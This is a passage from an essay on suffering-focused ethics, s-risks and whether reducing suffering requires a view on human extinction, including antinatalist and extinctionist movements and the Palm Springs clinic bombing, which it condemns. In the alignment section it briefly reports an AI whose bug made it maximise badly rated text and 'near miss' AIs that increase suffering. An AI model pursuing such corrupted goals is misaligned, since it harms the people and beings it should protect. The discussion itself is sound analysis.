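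In more recent work, DiGiovanni argues that cluelessness undermines the usual reasons for trying to do good effectively. Vinding doubts that we are so clueless. He thinks it would be a striking coincidence if weighing everything we know left us at exactly complete agnosticism. This is a good reply to someone who claims that the considerations balance perfectly. Vinding means it to apply to every form of complete agnosticism, but it has less force against someone who holds that the evidence supports only a wide range. New evidence could narrow the range from 0.1–0.5 to 0.15–0.45, and 0.275 would still lie inside it.

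In his main replies, Vinding grants cluelessness for the sake of argument. In *Reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* (2025), he imagines a person who is 95 per cent confident that all consequences matter and 5 per cent confident that only those we can realistically assess matter. If she is clueless about the total consequences, she gets no guidance from the first view, but under the second she should still relieve suffering that she can foresee and prevent. Vinding argues that she should follow the second view because no other view she holds opposes it, and even a tiny amount of confidence is enough to break a tie.

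How far ahead such a person should look is an open question. In one of Vinding's simple models, which gives less weight to later consequences, 99 per cent of the value we can influence lies in the next 700 years. Another model, with a different discount and a population that spreads through space, extends the period to about 10,000 years. Vinding commits to neither model and says a limited view need not use a discount.

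A critic replied to the post that the answer can depend on which limit we choose. Suppose a donation to a charity that makes the slaughter of farm animals less painful also raises the price of meat from larger animals, and that this eventually leads to more suffering among wild animals. We would favour the donation if we considered only the first few years, but may oppose it if we looked further ahead. If we have no principled reason to choose one limit over the other, we are clueless again. Vinding answered that discount rates were just one way to illustrate his approach, but the critic pointed out that any other limit needs a justification too. Vinding admits that the exact boundary remains an open problem.

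Vinding has since proposed a virtue-based approach that doesn't depend on where the boundary lies. He imagines a general who could immediately stop his soldiers from torturing people, but who gets no guidance from his usual moral theories because the long-term consequences are so uncertain. A compassionate person would stop the torture anyway. Similarly, someone who can save either 10 or 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive shows more compassion by saving the 1,000, whatever happens in the distant future. This is a convincing account of how to respond to immediate suffering, but it doesn't predict whether human survival or extinction would lead to less suffering.

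Cluelessness about long-term effects weakens the argument from s-risks to extinction at least as much as it weakens the case for survival. If we can't tell whether those effects would be good or bad overall, we can't say that extinction would prevent more suffering than it allowed. A view that considers only foreseeable consequences would give great weight to the fear, pain and loss in a catastrophe that killed everyone, and little or none to a spacefaring civilisation thousands of years later. It would also give s-risks lower priority, except for those that might arise soon enough for us to foresee and influence.

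## Can one work on suffering risks without a view on extinction?

Someone who can't tell whether extinction would lead to more suffering or less may want to leave that question open and work on reducing s-risks. She can argue that nearly every moral view counts astronomical suffering as bad, so on nearly every view it is good to make it less likely in the futures where humanity survives, and that she doesn't need to decide whether humanity should survive to do this work.

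This response works for some ways of reducing s-risks and fails for others, depending on what else they change.

### How far do moral views agree?

Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide, argues from moral uncertainty for reducing suffering risks. People disagree about what makes a future good, but most views hold that we should prevent severe suffering. Someone unsure which view is right can therefore choose an action that does well on many of them, even if it isn't the top priority on most of them or on the view she favors. Suppose she divides her confidence between a view that values pleasure, one that values knowledge and one on which nothing is good in itself. A plan to fill the future with simple pleasures does well only on the first view, while a plan to prevent mass torture does well on all three.

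Max Daniel went further in his talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, claiming that all plausible value systems regard suffering as undesirable, other things being equal. A strict retributivist might disagree, since she thinks it is good in itself for wrongdoers to suffer. But even she has no reason to want innocent beings to suffer, and the victims would be innocent in most of the scenarios people worry about.

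The words "other things being equal" are more problematic. In a 2018 analysis of priorities for people who mainly want to prevent bad outcomes, Lukas Gloor imagines a near-utopian future in which some problem makes part of the population suffer. Almost everyone would welcome a solution that removed only the problem, but very few would welcome one that also removed all the happiness. So people can agree that the suffering is bad without accepting every way of preventing it.

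### What has to stay the same

The earlier formula shows which other things must be equal. It gave the value of survival as (1 − q)G − wqS, where q is the chance of an s-risk outcome if humanity survives, G is the value of a future without one, S is the amount of suffering in the s-risk outcome and w is the weight on that suffering. Call this value v. If s is the chance that humanity survives and E is the value of extinction, then

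total value = s × v + (1 − s) × E.

This example keeps the invented figures G = 50, S = 100 and E = 0, and sets the chance of survival, s, at 0.8. The table compares doing nothing with two measures that both cut q from 0.1 to 0.09. One doesn't change s, and the other lowers it to 0.76.

| | Chance of survival | Chance of an s-risk outcome if we survive | Total value, w = 1 | Total value, w = 10 |
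|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 0.8 | 0.1 | 28 | −44 |
| Safer future, same chance of survival | 0.8 | 0.09 | 29.2 | −35.6 |
| Safer future, lower chance of survival | 0.76 | 0.09 | 27.74 | −33.82 |

When survival stays at 0.8, both people gain, although one thinks survival much better than extinction and the other thinks it much worse. This doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. With s fixed, cutting q by an amount d adds

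s × d × (G + wS)

to the total. E has dropped out, because extinction is exactly as likely as before and contributes the same amount whatever it is worth. The gain is positive whenever G is greater than −wS, which means only that a future without the s-risk outcome is better than a future with it. Even a minimalist can accept this. If she counts only the ordinary suffering in the good future, so that G is −30, and keeps w at 1, the measure still gains her 0.8 × 0.01 × 70 = 0.56.

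When the chance of survival also changes, the total changes by an additional amount, the change in s multiplied by (v − E), with v taken at the new value of q. The difference v − E is the gap in value between survival and extinction, which the agnostic hoped not to judge. At w = 1 the safer future is worth 36.5, so a drop of four percentage points in the chance of survival lowers the total by 1.46, more than the 1.2 gained from the lower q. At w = 10 the safer future is worth −44.5, so the same drop raises the total by 1.78, on top of the 8.4 gained from the lower q. The two people now disagree about whether to adopt the measure, and they can't settle this without discussing extinction.

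The two people can still agree on a measure that has small side effects on survival. The person with w = 1 approves as long as the chance of survival stays above about 76.7 per cent, and the person with w = 10 approves even if the measure raises it to 98.8 per cent, so both approve between those limits. They disagree only when a measure changes the chance of survival a lot and q comparatively little.

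The measure must also leave the good futures roughly as good. Suppose it leaves survival at 0.8 but lowers G from 50 to 48, perhaps because it bans some risky but valuable technology. At w = 1 the total falls from 28 to about 27.7, while at w = 10 it rises from −44 to about −37. As in Gloor's flawed utopia, though in a milder form, people who use different values of w would disagree about the measure, even though it doesn't change the chance of extinction.

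To stay neutral about extinction, the agnostic also has to aim at lowering q, the chance of an s-risk outcome given that humanity survives, rather than the overall chance of one. The overall chance is s × q, which is 8 per cent if nobody does anything, 7.2 per cent if only q drops, and 6.84 per cent if the chance of survival drops too. If she measures success by the overall chance, she will count a lower chance of survival as progress, at least if nobody replaces us. The case for s-risk work doesn't automatically support aiming at q specifically. One premise in the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide is that we should reduce the expected amount of intense suffering, and extinction could do that too.

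### Measures that change little else

Daniel's talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk gives an artificial example of a measure that lowers q but barely changes s. Making sure that a superintelligent AI shut itself down after 1,000 years would do little to prevent extinction, because the AI would still have plenty of time to kill everyone. But it would prevent any suffering that the AI would otherwise have kept going for millions of years. Disaster shelters are the opposite case, since Daniel thinks they may make extinction less likely but, to a first approximation, don't change how the future goes if humanity survives. He says the same of work to stop a pandemic from killing everyone.

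Real proposals are less tidy. DiGiovanni divides them into targeted measures, which try to block a particular route to an s-risk, and broad ones, such as improving political institutions. The attraction of a targeted measure is that it affects only a few factors, which people can understand comparatively well, so it is less likely to backfire. Its weakness is that it relies on one account of how things could go wrong, and that account may leave out something crucial. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide leaves open which approach deals better with our ignorance. Among targeted measures, DiGiovanni considers these the most robust:

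- research on AI designs that are less prone to destructive conflict, or to errors that turn a compassionate goal into a harmful one;
- some research in decision theory, including on how agents who reason alike can cooperate;
- coordination between AI laboratories, and better security within them;
- research on the features of future civilisations that bear on s-risks, such as how likely aliens are to settle space and how compassionate they might be.

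Two AI systems could both want to avoid a war and still fail to agree, because each was trained with a different but reasonable idea of a fair division. Researchers who work on conflict therefore look for bargaining procedures that both systems would have reason to adopt. They also study ways for agents to reveal private information, since each side may otherwise gamble that the other is bluffing.

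Another proposal is to give an AI a "surrogate goal". Suppose an AI cares about simulated people, and a rival might threaten to torture them unless the AI gives way. Its designers could train it to care just as much about preventing something harmless, such as the destruction of a worthless object. The rival then has as much to gain by threatening the object instead, and if it carries out the threat, nobody suffers. The AI keeps its other aims, so the change should disturb very little else, and it would be hard to find a moral view that counts against it.

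All of these measures change the chance of survival at least slightly. A war between powerful AI systems could kill everyone, so preventing one protects humanity as well as reducing s-risks. Laboratories that coordinate can take precautions that they would skip in a race, and some of those precautions guard against extinction. The side effects therefore mostly make survival more likely. People who think survival is good will welcome them. On the figures above, the person with w = 10 would tolerate a large increase in the chance of survival for a one-point cut in q, but an increase of only about one and a half points if the cut were a tenth as large.

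Some broad measures are harder to assess. Persuading people to care about more kinds of beings could prevent future societies from ignoring those beings' suffering. But DiGiovanni warns that it might also lead a spacefaring civilisation to create such beings in huge numbers because it valued their lives, and some of them could be miserable. Whether that outcome would be good or bad overall depends on how one weighs the happy lives against the miserable ones.

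### Dividing money and effort

An agnostic can judge a single measure on its merits, but a foundation with a limited budget has to compare measures. Suppose it can afford either a project that cuts q by one percentage point or a project that raises the chance of survival by five. At w = 1 the first is worth 1.2 and the second 1.75, so the foundation should fund the second. At w = 10 the first is worth 8.4 and the second −2.75. If the foundation refuses to take a view on extinction, it has no basis for choosing between them. But if the survival project would add only two points, it is worth 0.7 at w = 1. The s-risk project is then better at either value of w, and the foundation can choose it without taking a view on extinction.

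An individual researcher may never need a view on extinction. Someone whose skills suit s-risk research much better than vaccine development has a good reason to stay in her field whatever she thinks of extinction. Gloor thinks that talent and motivation can make up for a difference of one or two orders of magnitude in effectiveness between two kinds of work.

Gloor explains why the disagreement about budgets can become so large. He calls a moral view "downside-focused" if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely, and "upside-focused" if it mainly recommends bringing about very good futures. The classification depends on facts as well as values, so a classical utilitarian who became convinced that the future would be terrible, and that nobody could make it good, would count as downside-focused. Gloor guesses, very roughly, that a view is downside-focused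 if it makes preventing extreme suffering 100 or perhaps 1,000 times as important as creating the greatest possible happiness.

He asks readers to imagine a 10 per cent chance that life on Earth goes on as it is, and a 10 per cent chance that space colonisation spreads suffering on an astronomical scale. One project would turn every future of the first kind into a paradise, and another would cut the chance of the second kind by one percentage point. If ordinary life on Earth contains one unit of suffering and the astronomical outcome contains a million, the first project prevents a tenth of a unit on average and the second prevents 10,000. A downside-focused person should therefore leave the work of creating a paradise to others and concentrate on preventing the worst outcomes.

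Gloor estimates that a pandemic or nuclear war large enough to destroy civilisation would in 80 to 90 per cent of cases only delay space colonisation, because survivors would rebuild. Preventing all such catastrophes would then make colonisation 10 to 20 per cent more likely. From this he tentatively concludes that the gain in stability mentioned earlier is not enough to compensate for the increase. He therefore considers work against these catastrophes unpromising for downside-focused people and possibly harmful by their standards. He adds that they should not try to increase the risk of extinction. His estimate relies largely on conversations with researchers who had studied recovery, and he says he felt least knowledgeable about this part of his analysis.

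A reader objected that the two categories group together people who want very different things. Someone who thinks no happiness can outweigh any suffering might want the world to end, while someone who gives suffering slightly more weight might want humanity to spread through space. Gloor answered that he was sorting views by the projects they recommend, and that on his forecast the second person would count as upside-focused. The reply is fair, but it means people can't place themselves in a category without first judging how good the future is likely to be, and that judgment also largely determines whether they prefer survival to extinction.

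Gloor doesn't think downside-focused people must be indifferent to survival. Someone who gives great weight to people alive now can treat preventing extinction as a high priority, because extinction would kill them, and still put preventing s-risks ahead of creating happy people. Such a person does have a view on extinction, which is that they oppose it, contrary to what critics expect.

She might postpone the verdict by keeping humanity alive until wiser people can decide. DiGiovanni reports that MacAskill has defended this course for people who are morally uncertain. But the people who end up in control may not be wise. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide adds that if people settle other star systems before humanity has reflected for long enough, the distances between settlements may prevent later generations from acting together on their conclusions.

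### Space settlement

Settling space is a separate decision from surviving, but it raises almost the same question. Suppose settlement would double everything in the surviving future, good and bad, without changing q. A future worth 35 at w = 1 would then be worth 70, and a future worth −55 at w = 10 would be worth −110. To decide whether to support settlement, one therefore has to judge whether the future is good on balance.

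People concerned about suffering have reasons both for and against settling space, even before they consider happiness, because settlers might rescue animals on other planets or create more suffering themselves. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, DiGiovanni therefore recommends making future agents more willing to help such animals if they are already settling space. Someone with no view on extinction can support this because it would improve what settlers do without giving anyone another reason to go.

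Someone who lobbies against space exploration has given up that neutrality. Her opponents can lobby for space exploration, and DiGiovanni points out that if the two campaigns cancel out, both sides have wasted their money.

### Which AI failures to guard against first

AI alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the goals their designers intend, could reduce both extinction risk and s-risks. An AI indifferent to human values could kill everyone and, as discussed earlier, could also create suffering minds if they were useful to it. But DiGiovanni gives three reasons to doubt that alignment work is robustly good for reducing s-risks. An AI with ordinary human values might still allow digital minds to suffer, or might spread sentient life without preventing the misery in it. Successful alignment could also give a cruel dictator a powerful tool. Finally, progress that falls just short of success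 could lead to what he calls a "near miss".

Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so an AI with a random goal is unlikely to try to increase it. But if designers almost succeed in making an AI that prevents suffering, its decisions will depend heavily on suffering, and one mistake could make it increase suffering instead. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide cites a harmless precedent from 2019, when OpenAI researchers tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, and a bug made it produce as much of that text as it could. Successful alignment could also give a cruel dictator a powerful tool.

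Suppose alignment research moves ten percentage points of probability away from takeover by an indifferent AI. Nine and a half points go to the good future, worth 50, and half a point goes to a near miss containing 100 units of suffering. If takeover is worth zero, the research gains 4.75 − 0.5 = 4.25 at w = 1 but loses 0.25 at w = 10. If one takeover in twenty would also have led to 100 units of suffering, alignment prevents as much suffering as it causes, and the gain is 4.75 at either weight. The two people then agree without changing their values, because their disagreement depended on a shared assumption about what an indifferent AI would do.

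Research aimed only at the near misses is easier to agree on. Turning that half point of near misses into harmless failures, worth zero, gains 0.5 at w = 1 and 5 at w = 10. Both people approve, although on these figures the first would still prefer to fund alignment in general. Gloor recommends methods that let people correct an AI after switching it on, and he thinks early designs should not try to fully specify human values. By downside-focused standards, he expects alignment work to be neutral or slightly good if it gives little attention to the worst failures, and strongly good if it takes special care over them.

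### Risking extreme suffering for a pure benefit

One can ask what risks people may impose on others instead of adding up outcomes. Knutsson (2025) takes this approach in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* and does not rely on any general theory such as utilitarianism. He doubts that anything has positive value, but says his analysis does not depend on that doubt.

His central idea concerns pure benefits, meaning benefits that do not reduce anything bad. If you find a badly injured person who will be in chronic pain for life unless she reaches a hospital soon, you may drive a little less carefully than usual, although this slightly increases the danger to pedestrians. You may not drive that way just to make somebody's pleasure more intense. Both drives impose the same risk on the same people, but only the first prevents something bad.

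Whether a risk is justified also depends on who consents to it, who benefits and who is harmed. An old hermit who goes swimming for fun may drown, but he chose the risk, he gets the enjoyment and his death would affect nobody else. It is much worse to risk another person's life without her consent to make yourself a fortune. Knutsson argues that attempts to fill space with happy beings resemble the second case, because the harm could be extreme, the victims can't consent, and the people who gain are different from the people who suffer. If the future goes badly, its victims cannot take comfort in the happiness of the good future, because that future and the people who would have enjoyed it will never exist.

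He is also suspicious of benefits that belong to no individual, such as the progress of science or the glory of a civilisation. People have accepted the misery of innocent victims for the glory of a nation, and he thinks it would be hard to explain why a similar sacrifice becomes acceptable when it is made for all of humanity.

These concerns lead to Knutsson's condition that work against extinction should generally not increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. The rule doesn't require a view on whether an empty world is better than a populated one, which might appeal to an agnostic, but its consequences are less neutral. If a disaster shelter raises the chance of survival from 0.8 to 0.84 and leaves q at 0.1, the overall chance of an s-risk outcome rises from 8 to 8.4 per cent. To satisfy the rule, the shelter would also have to lower q to about 0.095. Read this way, the rule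 forbids almost any measure whose only effect is to help humanity survive.

Applying the rule only to q would avoid this result, but Knutsson's reasons support the stricter reading. He writes that we enable the suffering of later generations by perpetuating our species, and that there is something selfish about a group preserving itself if this puts future beings in greater danger.

However, preventing extinction isn't usually a pure benefit. Someone who stops a deadly pandemic saves billions of people from illness and death, which makes her more like the driver with the injured passenger. Knutsson counts each of those deaths as a personal disaster. It is hard to say how great a risk to future beings we may accept to save people alive now. The hospital example doesn't help much, since the driver adds only slightly to the danger pedestrians face. If enabling later suffering were a decisive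 objection, it would also count against curing a young woman who hopes to have children. Knutsson mentions that saving lives can have such effects, but he doesn't claim we should let people die.

The projects he recommends should appeal to people with different views on extinction. One is to help the victims of wars of aggression in ways that also strengthen their defences, which relieves suffering now and may discourage later aggressors. Another is moral improvement, including greater compassion and caution. But he also wants people to feel that there are enough people already and that a planet without sentient beings is enough in its own right. Someone who hopes for a large and flourishing future has good reason to oppose spreading that attitude, even if it made s-risks less likely.

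### Do common views already favour preventing the worst?

Magnus Vinding argues that people don't need unusual moral views to prioritise worst cases. According to the summary of his 2022 essay in the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, commonly held views imply that another miserable life is just as bad however many already exist, while additional happy lives add less and less value as their number grows.

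Suppose the first billion happy lives add 50 units of value and each further billion adds half as much as the one before, while every billion miserable lives subtracts 50. Growing from one billion lives to ten billion then adds just under 50 units if the lives are happy and subtracts 450 if they are miserable. With populations this large, stopping a bad future from becoming enormous matters more than making a good one enormous. Someone who thinks so can still consider a world of one billion happy people far better than an empty one, so her priority doesn't come from a preference for extinction.

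But the same view can imply that survival is bad if the future population is larger. If there is a 90 per cent chance of ten billion happy lives and a 10 per cent chance of ten billion miserable ones, survival is worth about 90 − 50 = 40. With 100 billion lives at the same probabilities, it is worth about 90 − 500 = −410, because the value of the happy future has almost reached its limit while the miserable one keeps getting worse. Vinding's argument gives people with ordinary views a reason to care about s-risks, but anyone who accepts it and expects a vast population will find it harder to avoid the ranking claim. To avoid it, they would need to think that the chance of a miserable future was very small, or that a much larger population would reduce that chance.

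### Improving the futures in which we survive

People with no special concern for suffering have recently separated survival from what comes after it in a similar way. In *Introducing Better Futures*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill distinguishes Surviving, which means avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or the permanent loss of human control, from Flourishing, which means improving the future we get if we avoid them. The essay is part of the series *Better Futures* (2025), which presents work on Flourishing as a complement to work against extinction.

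MacAskill calculates the expected value of the future by multiplying our chance of survival by the value of the future if we survive. The *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* gives his example of an 80 per cent chance of survival and a future that achieves 10 per cent of the best feasible value, which makes the expected value 8 per cent of the best. Making survival certain would raise this to 10 per cent, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain 36 times as large. Raising the quality of surviving futures from 10 to 12.5 per cent would increase expected value as much as removing every threat to survival.

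MacAskill and Guive Assadi develop the argument in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which criticises "Maxipok", Bostrom's principle that altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. They think the principle makes sense only if nearly all possible futures are either close to the best or close to worthless, so that little matters except which kind we get. They expect many possible futures to fall in between. For example, different groups might settle different star systems and be able to defend them indefinitely. The value of the whole would then depend on what share of space went to groups that used it well, which could be anything from none to all.

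Forethought's summary, *Against Maxipok*, describes a case in which the world's governments could form a single state strong enough to prevent terrorists from wiping out humanity. This would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also make authoritarian rule permanent and reduce the value of the future by 5 per cent. Under Maxipok, forming the state would still be the right choice, even though the expected value of the future would fall from 99 to 95 per cent of what a free future would be worth.

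Such effects matter only if they last. MacAskill and Assadi think some values, institutions or distribution of power are at least as likely to become effectively permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct, perhaps because AI systems enforce a constitution that nobody can change. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, DiGiovanni uses a similar idea to answer the objection that we are clueless about the long run. He argues that if the world may soon settle into one of several lasting conditions, some more prone to s-risks than others, we need to predict only which one our actions make more likely, not everything that happens afterwards. He admits that it may still be very hard to tell which conditions are the dangerous ones.

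One reader of *Against Maxipok* pointed out that rival governments can agree not to end the world far more easily than they can agree on which values should shape it. This advantage of working on survival may extend in part to preventing s-risks, since people who want different futures can often agree on which ones would be worst.

The argument about Flourishing supports the agnostic's claim that improving surviving futures is a separate task, but MacAskill's arithmetic is not neutral about extinction, because it gives roughly zero value to failing to survive and a positive value to surviving. In their essay, MacAskill and Assadi give a reason to question that positive value. They note that goodness may have an upper limit while badness almost certainly has no lower one, and that preventing extinction could then generally make the future worse. They mention this to show that an upper limit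 on value does not support Maxipok, not to recommend extinction.

People who agree to improve surviving futures can still disagree about what to improve. Suppose one project raises G from 50 to 55 by making happy lives happier, and another cuts q from 0.1 to 0.09. With survival at 0.8, the first gains 3.6 whether w is 1 or 10, while the second gains 1.2 at w = 1 and 8.4 at w = 10. Someone with w = 1 would therefore fund the first project and someone with w = 10 the second, though both would be glad to see either succeed. A minimalist would see no gain in the first unless the happier lives also contained less suffering.

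MacAskill is unsure how much anyone can achieve. In *Introducing Better Futures* he calls this the strongest argument against his perspective, so he claims only that work on Flourishing is comparable in priority to work on Surviving. He lists several promising areas, including preventing a few people from concentrating power, deciding how to govern space and settling the rights of digital beings. People trying to prevent s-risks have reasons to work on all three, since a cruel ruler, a careless expansion into space or a population of digital workers without legal protection could each lead to enormous suffering.

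## Do people who prioritise suffering promote extinction?

A few writers and groups have openly called for the extinction of humanity or of all sentient life. Most cite the hardship of ordinary life or argue that it is wrong to create people without their consent. The main writers on s-risks have argued against promoting extinction, though at least one concedes that a painless end to all sentient life would be better than its continuing as it is.

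### Schopenhauer and von Hartmann

Arthur Schopenhauer, writing in 1819, was probably the first person to recommend human extinction purely to end suffering, according to *Solve suffering by blowing up the universe?* (Moynihan, 2020). About 1,600 years ago, Augustine also suggested that people stop having children, but he wanted to hasten the Last Judgement and the eternal joy that would follow. Schopenhauer urged people to spare coming generations the burden of existence, and he accepted that the human race would die out if everyone obeyed. He did not worry about the animals left behind, because he believed that the external world depends on minds like ours to perceive it, so animal suffering would end when human minds did.

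His follower Eduard von Hartmann objected in 1869 that this would not work, because another self-conscious species would eventually evolve on Earth and the misery would start again. He also believed that there was life on other planets, most of it too unintelligent to help itself. He concluded that humans had a duty to "cause the whole kosmos to disappear", though he never made clear how anyone could do so, and he hoped that beings elsewhere would do it if we failed.

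Von Hartmann comes closer than most advocates of extinction to arguing from astronomical suffering. Misery on a great many planets would be a natural s-risk in Baumann's sense. But von Hartmann thought misery was a normal part of existence, so his argument did not depend on the possibility of an unusually terrible future. He thought human extinction was not enough because the universe is so large, but he would have wanted to end life on Earth even if it were the only inhabited planet. S-risk authors today share his worry about successors, but they treat it as a reason to doubt that extinction would help, while he treated it as a reason to destroy more.

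Moynihan replies that von Hartmann confuses getting rid of suffering with getting rid of sufferers, and that we could remove the causes of pain instead. Moynihan cites David Pearce's view that genetic engineering could one day phase out suffering and leave humans and other animals motivated by degrees of bliss. That possibility, like Pearce's hope of rescuing life elsewhere, would give someone who puts suffering first a reason to want humanity to survive.

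The distinction is sound, and it shows that von Hartmann overlooked an option. Whether that option is feasible depends on technology that nobody has yet, and a reader who agrees with Schopenhauer that existence is pain will deny that life without suffering is possible. If Pearce's method and von Hartmann's would both work completely, someone who cares only about suffering would choose whichever was quicker or more reliable. The distinction matters more to people who also value other things. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) says that letting sentient life continue without extreme suffering could be better than ending it, depending on what else one considers valuable.

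### Benatar and the last guinea pig

David Benatar's argument for antinatalism requires only that a life contain some pain, however little, not astronomical suffering. He would prefer sentient life to end sooner rather than later. But he recommends extinction only through ceasing to reproduce, not through killing.

Matti Häyry devised a thought experiment to test how firm this distinction is. You are the last human alive, and you are dying. Your companion Marzipan, the last guinea pig, is healthy and could live for quite some time, but without your care her life would become miserable. You can kill her painlessly before you die. Häyry expected Benatar to approve of killing her, partly because Benatar holds that abortion is morally required before a foetus becomes sentient, which he puts at around 28 to 30 weeks of gestation.

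Benatar did not approve. He said that killing Marzipan would be right if she were suffering unspeakably now, but that the prospect of a normal life for a significant period made the case harder. He thinks a sentient being has at least a rudimentary interest in continuing to exist. Killing Marzipan would end the life of an existing sentient being, unlike an early abortion, which prevents one from coming into existence.

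Benatar's critics may wonder how existence can be so bad if ending it is not a benefit. In an essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding suggests the minimalist answer, which is that death is bad because of the suffering, thwarted preferences and unfinished projects it involves. This explanation works well for most humans but less well for a guinea pig, which has no projects, so Benatar has to say that even a creature without plans has an interest in staying alive.

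He is also cautious about wild animals. He says that if antinatalism means it is wrong to create sentient beings, it does not usually apply to them, because animals are not moral agents and do no wrong by breeding. If it means that coming into existence has negative value, we may have some reason to prevent them from breeding, unless there are strong reasons not to interfere. He has dismissed as hubris the idea that humans, given their record, could be the great relievers of the world's suffering.

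### An argument from manipulation

In *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption*, Häyry and Sukenick (2024) defend antinatalism without relying on its best-known arguments. They find the argument that all lives are of poor quality unconvincing, the argument from an asymmetry between good and bad incomprehensible, and the argument from lack of consent complicated.

Häyry and Sukenick's own argument starts from the premise that it is wrong to cause suffering that no meaning redeems. They think human life has no cosmic purpose. In their view, having children can give nearly everyone a purpose, but only if adults train the young to want children before they can form their own ideas of a happy life. They regard this training as manipulation and conclude that parents corrupt themselves morally by having children.

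This argument depends on ordinary hardship, because without suffering there would be nothing for meaning to redeem. The chance of a vast future catastrophe plays no part in it. The argument is also open to doubt, because many people find purpose in friendship, work or music without anyone having trained them to reproduce, and it is unclear why that purpose could not redeem the suffering in their lives. Häyry and Sukenick do not claim that their conclusions are valid for everyone, but offer them to readers whose temperament and background beliefs resemble their own.

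They accept that humanity will die out if nobody has children, and argue that voluntary extinction should not disturb us too much. Häyry calls his own position "Vexan", short for voluntarily extinctionist antinatalism. It allows rational persuasion but rules out coercion and manipulation. He does not extend it to wild animals, because he thinks we should know much more about the effects before trying to reduce their birth rates.

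### Groups that campaign for extinction

Some campaigns for human extinction do not put the reduction of suffering first. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, founded by Les Knight, asks people to stop breeding so that the biosphere can recover. The philosopher Patricia MacCormack also wants humans to disappear and leave the planet to other animals. Both would phase out domesticated animals, in MacCormack's case by sterilising them, but neither would interfere with wild animals to end their suffering.

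Efilism, named after "life" spelled backwards, goes further and holds that all sentient life should end. It grew out of videos by a YouTuber known as Inmendham, who describes life as a system of consumption, reproduction, cannibalism and addiction. Efilists often discuss an imaginary button that would end all sentient life. Knight and MacCormack have both called this hubris, much as Benatar has. The efilist argument is based on needs and cravings that animals have now, and would be the same if nobody ever left the Earth.

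The risk of future suffering matters more in *Extinctionism*, a statement by the Pro Extinction Movement, which began in 2024. According to the statement, extinctionists would favour extinction even in a world with no suffering, as long as there was even a slight chance of suffering arising. They want a strong and healthy humanity to abolish the suffering of animals first, then the suffering of any life elsewhere in the cosmos, and finally its own.

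This argument uses the possibility of unlimited suffering but does not depend on it. If any risk of suffering outweighs any amount of pleasure, a small chance of one bad life is enough to reach the same conclusion. Most of the statement is about the present, including its claim that over 99.9 per cent of the animals and humans born die before adulthood. It also claims that nature has wired its opponents' brains to reject the idea, which would allow the movement to dismiss any objection without answering it.

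The movement describes itself as lawful and opposed to violence and self-harm. That description fits what its members do now, but it is hard to reconcile with the movement's goal, since most people and animals would not agree to die. The movement's statement treats objections about consent as defence mechanisms and expresses only the hope that the method will be quick and painless.

### The Palm Springs attack

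In May 2025 a 25-year-old man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. The FBI called it an act of terrorism. In a recording he left, he complained that he had been brought into the world without his consent. Federal investigators described his ideology as antinatalist and "pro-mortalist", meaning that he thought it better not to exist. Moderators of a large antinatalist forum on Reddit condemned the attack.

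Many antinatalists share the attacker's complaint about consent, but it has no connection with s-risks and does not justify hurting anyone. People who think it wrong to create a person without her consent have at least as much reason to think it wrong to injure or kill her without it. Vinding had written five years earlier that reducing suffering almost certainly requires a firm commitment to non-violence.

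### Why an attempt would probably make things worse

Vinding and DiGiovanni both give reasons against promoting extinction that are meant to persuade people whose values might favour it. One is that extinction might not reduce suffering, since whoever took our place could cause more of it. Vinding thinks this uncertainty alone is a strong reason not to try to end human civilisation.

Failed attempts to cause extinction are a more immediate danger. DiGiovanni warns that deliberately raising the risk of extinction could also raise the risk of catastrophes that leave survivors. Vinding expects any attempt to end sentient life on Earth to damage stability, cooperation and concern for suffering, and so to increase extreme suffering on average. He quotes an anonymous 2015 FAQ on negative utilitarianism, according to which the difference between no future and a decent one is much smaller than the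 difference between a decent future and one that goes badly wrong.

Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose an empty world contains no suffering, a decent future contains 10 units and a terrible one contains 1,000. If the terrible future has a 10 per cent chance, expected suffering is 109 units. A campaign for extinction with a 1 per cent chance of success would prevent 1.09 units on average. But if it failed and left people less willing to cooperate, each percentage point it added to the chance of the terrible future would increase expected suffering by 9.9 units. An increase of just over 0.1 percentage points would cancel the benefit. For a campaign with a 50 per cent chance of success, the increase would have to exceed 11 points.

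Nobody can measure these quantities, but the comparison explains why someone who counts only suffering could oppose a campaign for extinction even if she didn't care about her reputation.

### Damage to the cause

DiGiovanni's first objection to disruptive or violent methods is that they could severely tarnish the cause of compassionately reducing suffering. He thinks such methods would be counterproductive even for someone who considers extinction good in principle.

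Many people support reducing suffering. Vinding cites a Future of Life Institute survey of more than 14,000 people, who chose minimising suffering more often than any other goal for a future civilisation, including maximising positive experiences. Most of those who chose it presumably wanted a civilisation to exist to pursue it. If the public came to associate reducing suffering with people who want to end all life, some of these supporters would probably turn away.

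Peaceful advocacy of voluntary extinction should do less damage. DiGiovanni mentions that tens of thousands of viewers responded well to a video sympathetic to the idea, although its creator did not usually address pessimists. He treats this as weak evidence that the general public will at least consider voluntary extinction.

Even so, peaceful advocacy may not be an effective way to reduce suffering. In the title of another essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding calls the match between antinatalism and reducing suffering "a case of suspicious convergence". His book makes a similar point about veganism and wider concern for animals. These goals are related to reducing suffering, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best way to pursue one were also the best way to pursue the others. An antinatalist campaign that persuaded a tenth of the population would not cause extinction.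 It would mostly reduce the number of children raised by people who care a great deal about suffering.

### Cooperation with people who disagree

Vinding uses an example of two political donors to illustrate the benefits of cooperation. A Republican and a Democrat each plan to give $1,000 to their own party. If they agree to give the money to a charity they both support instead, neither party gains an advantage and the charity receives $2,000. Each donor may prefer this to making donations that cancel out.

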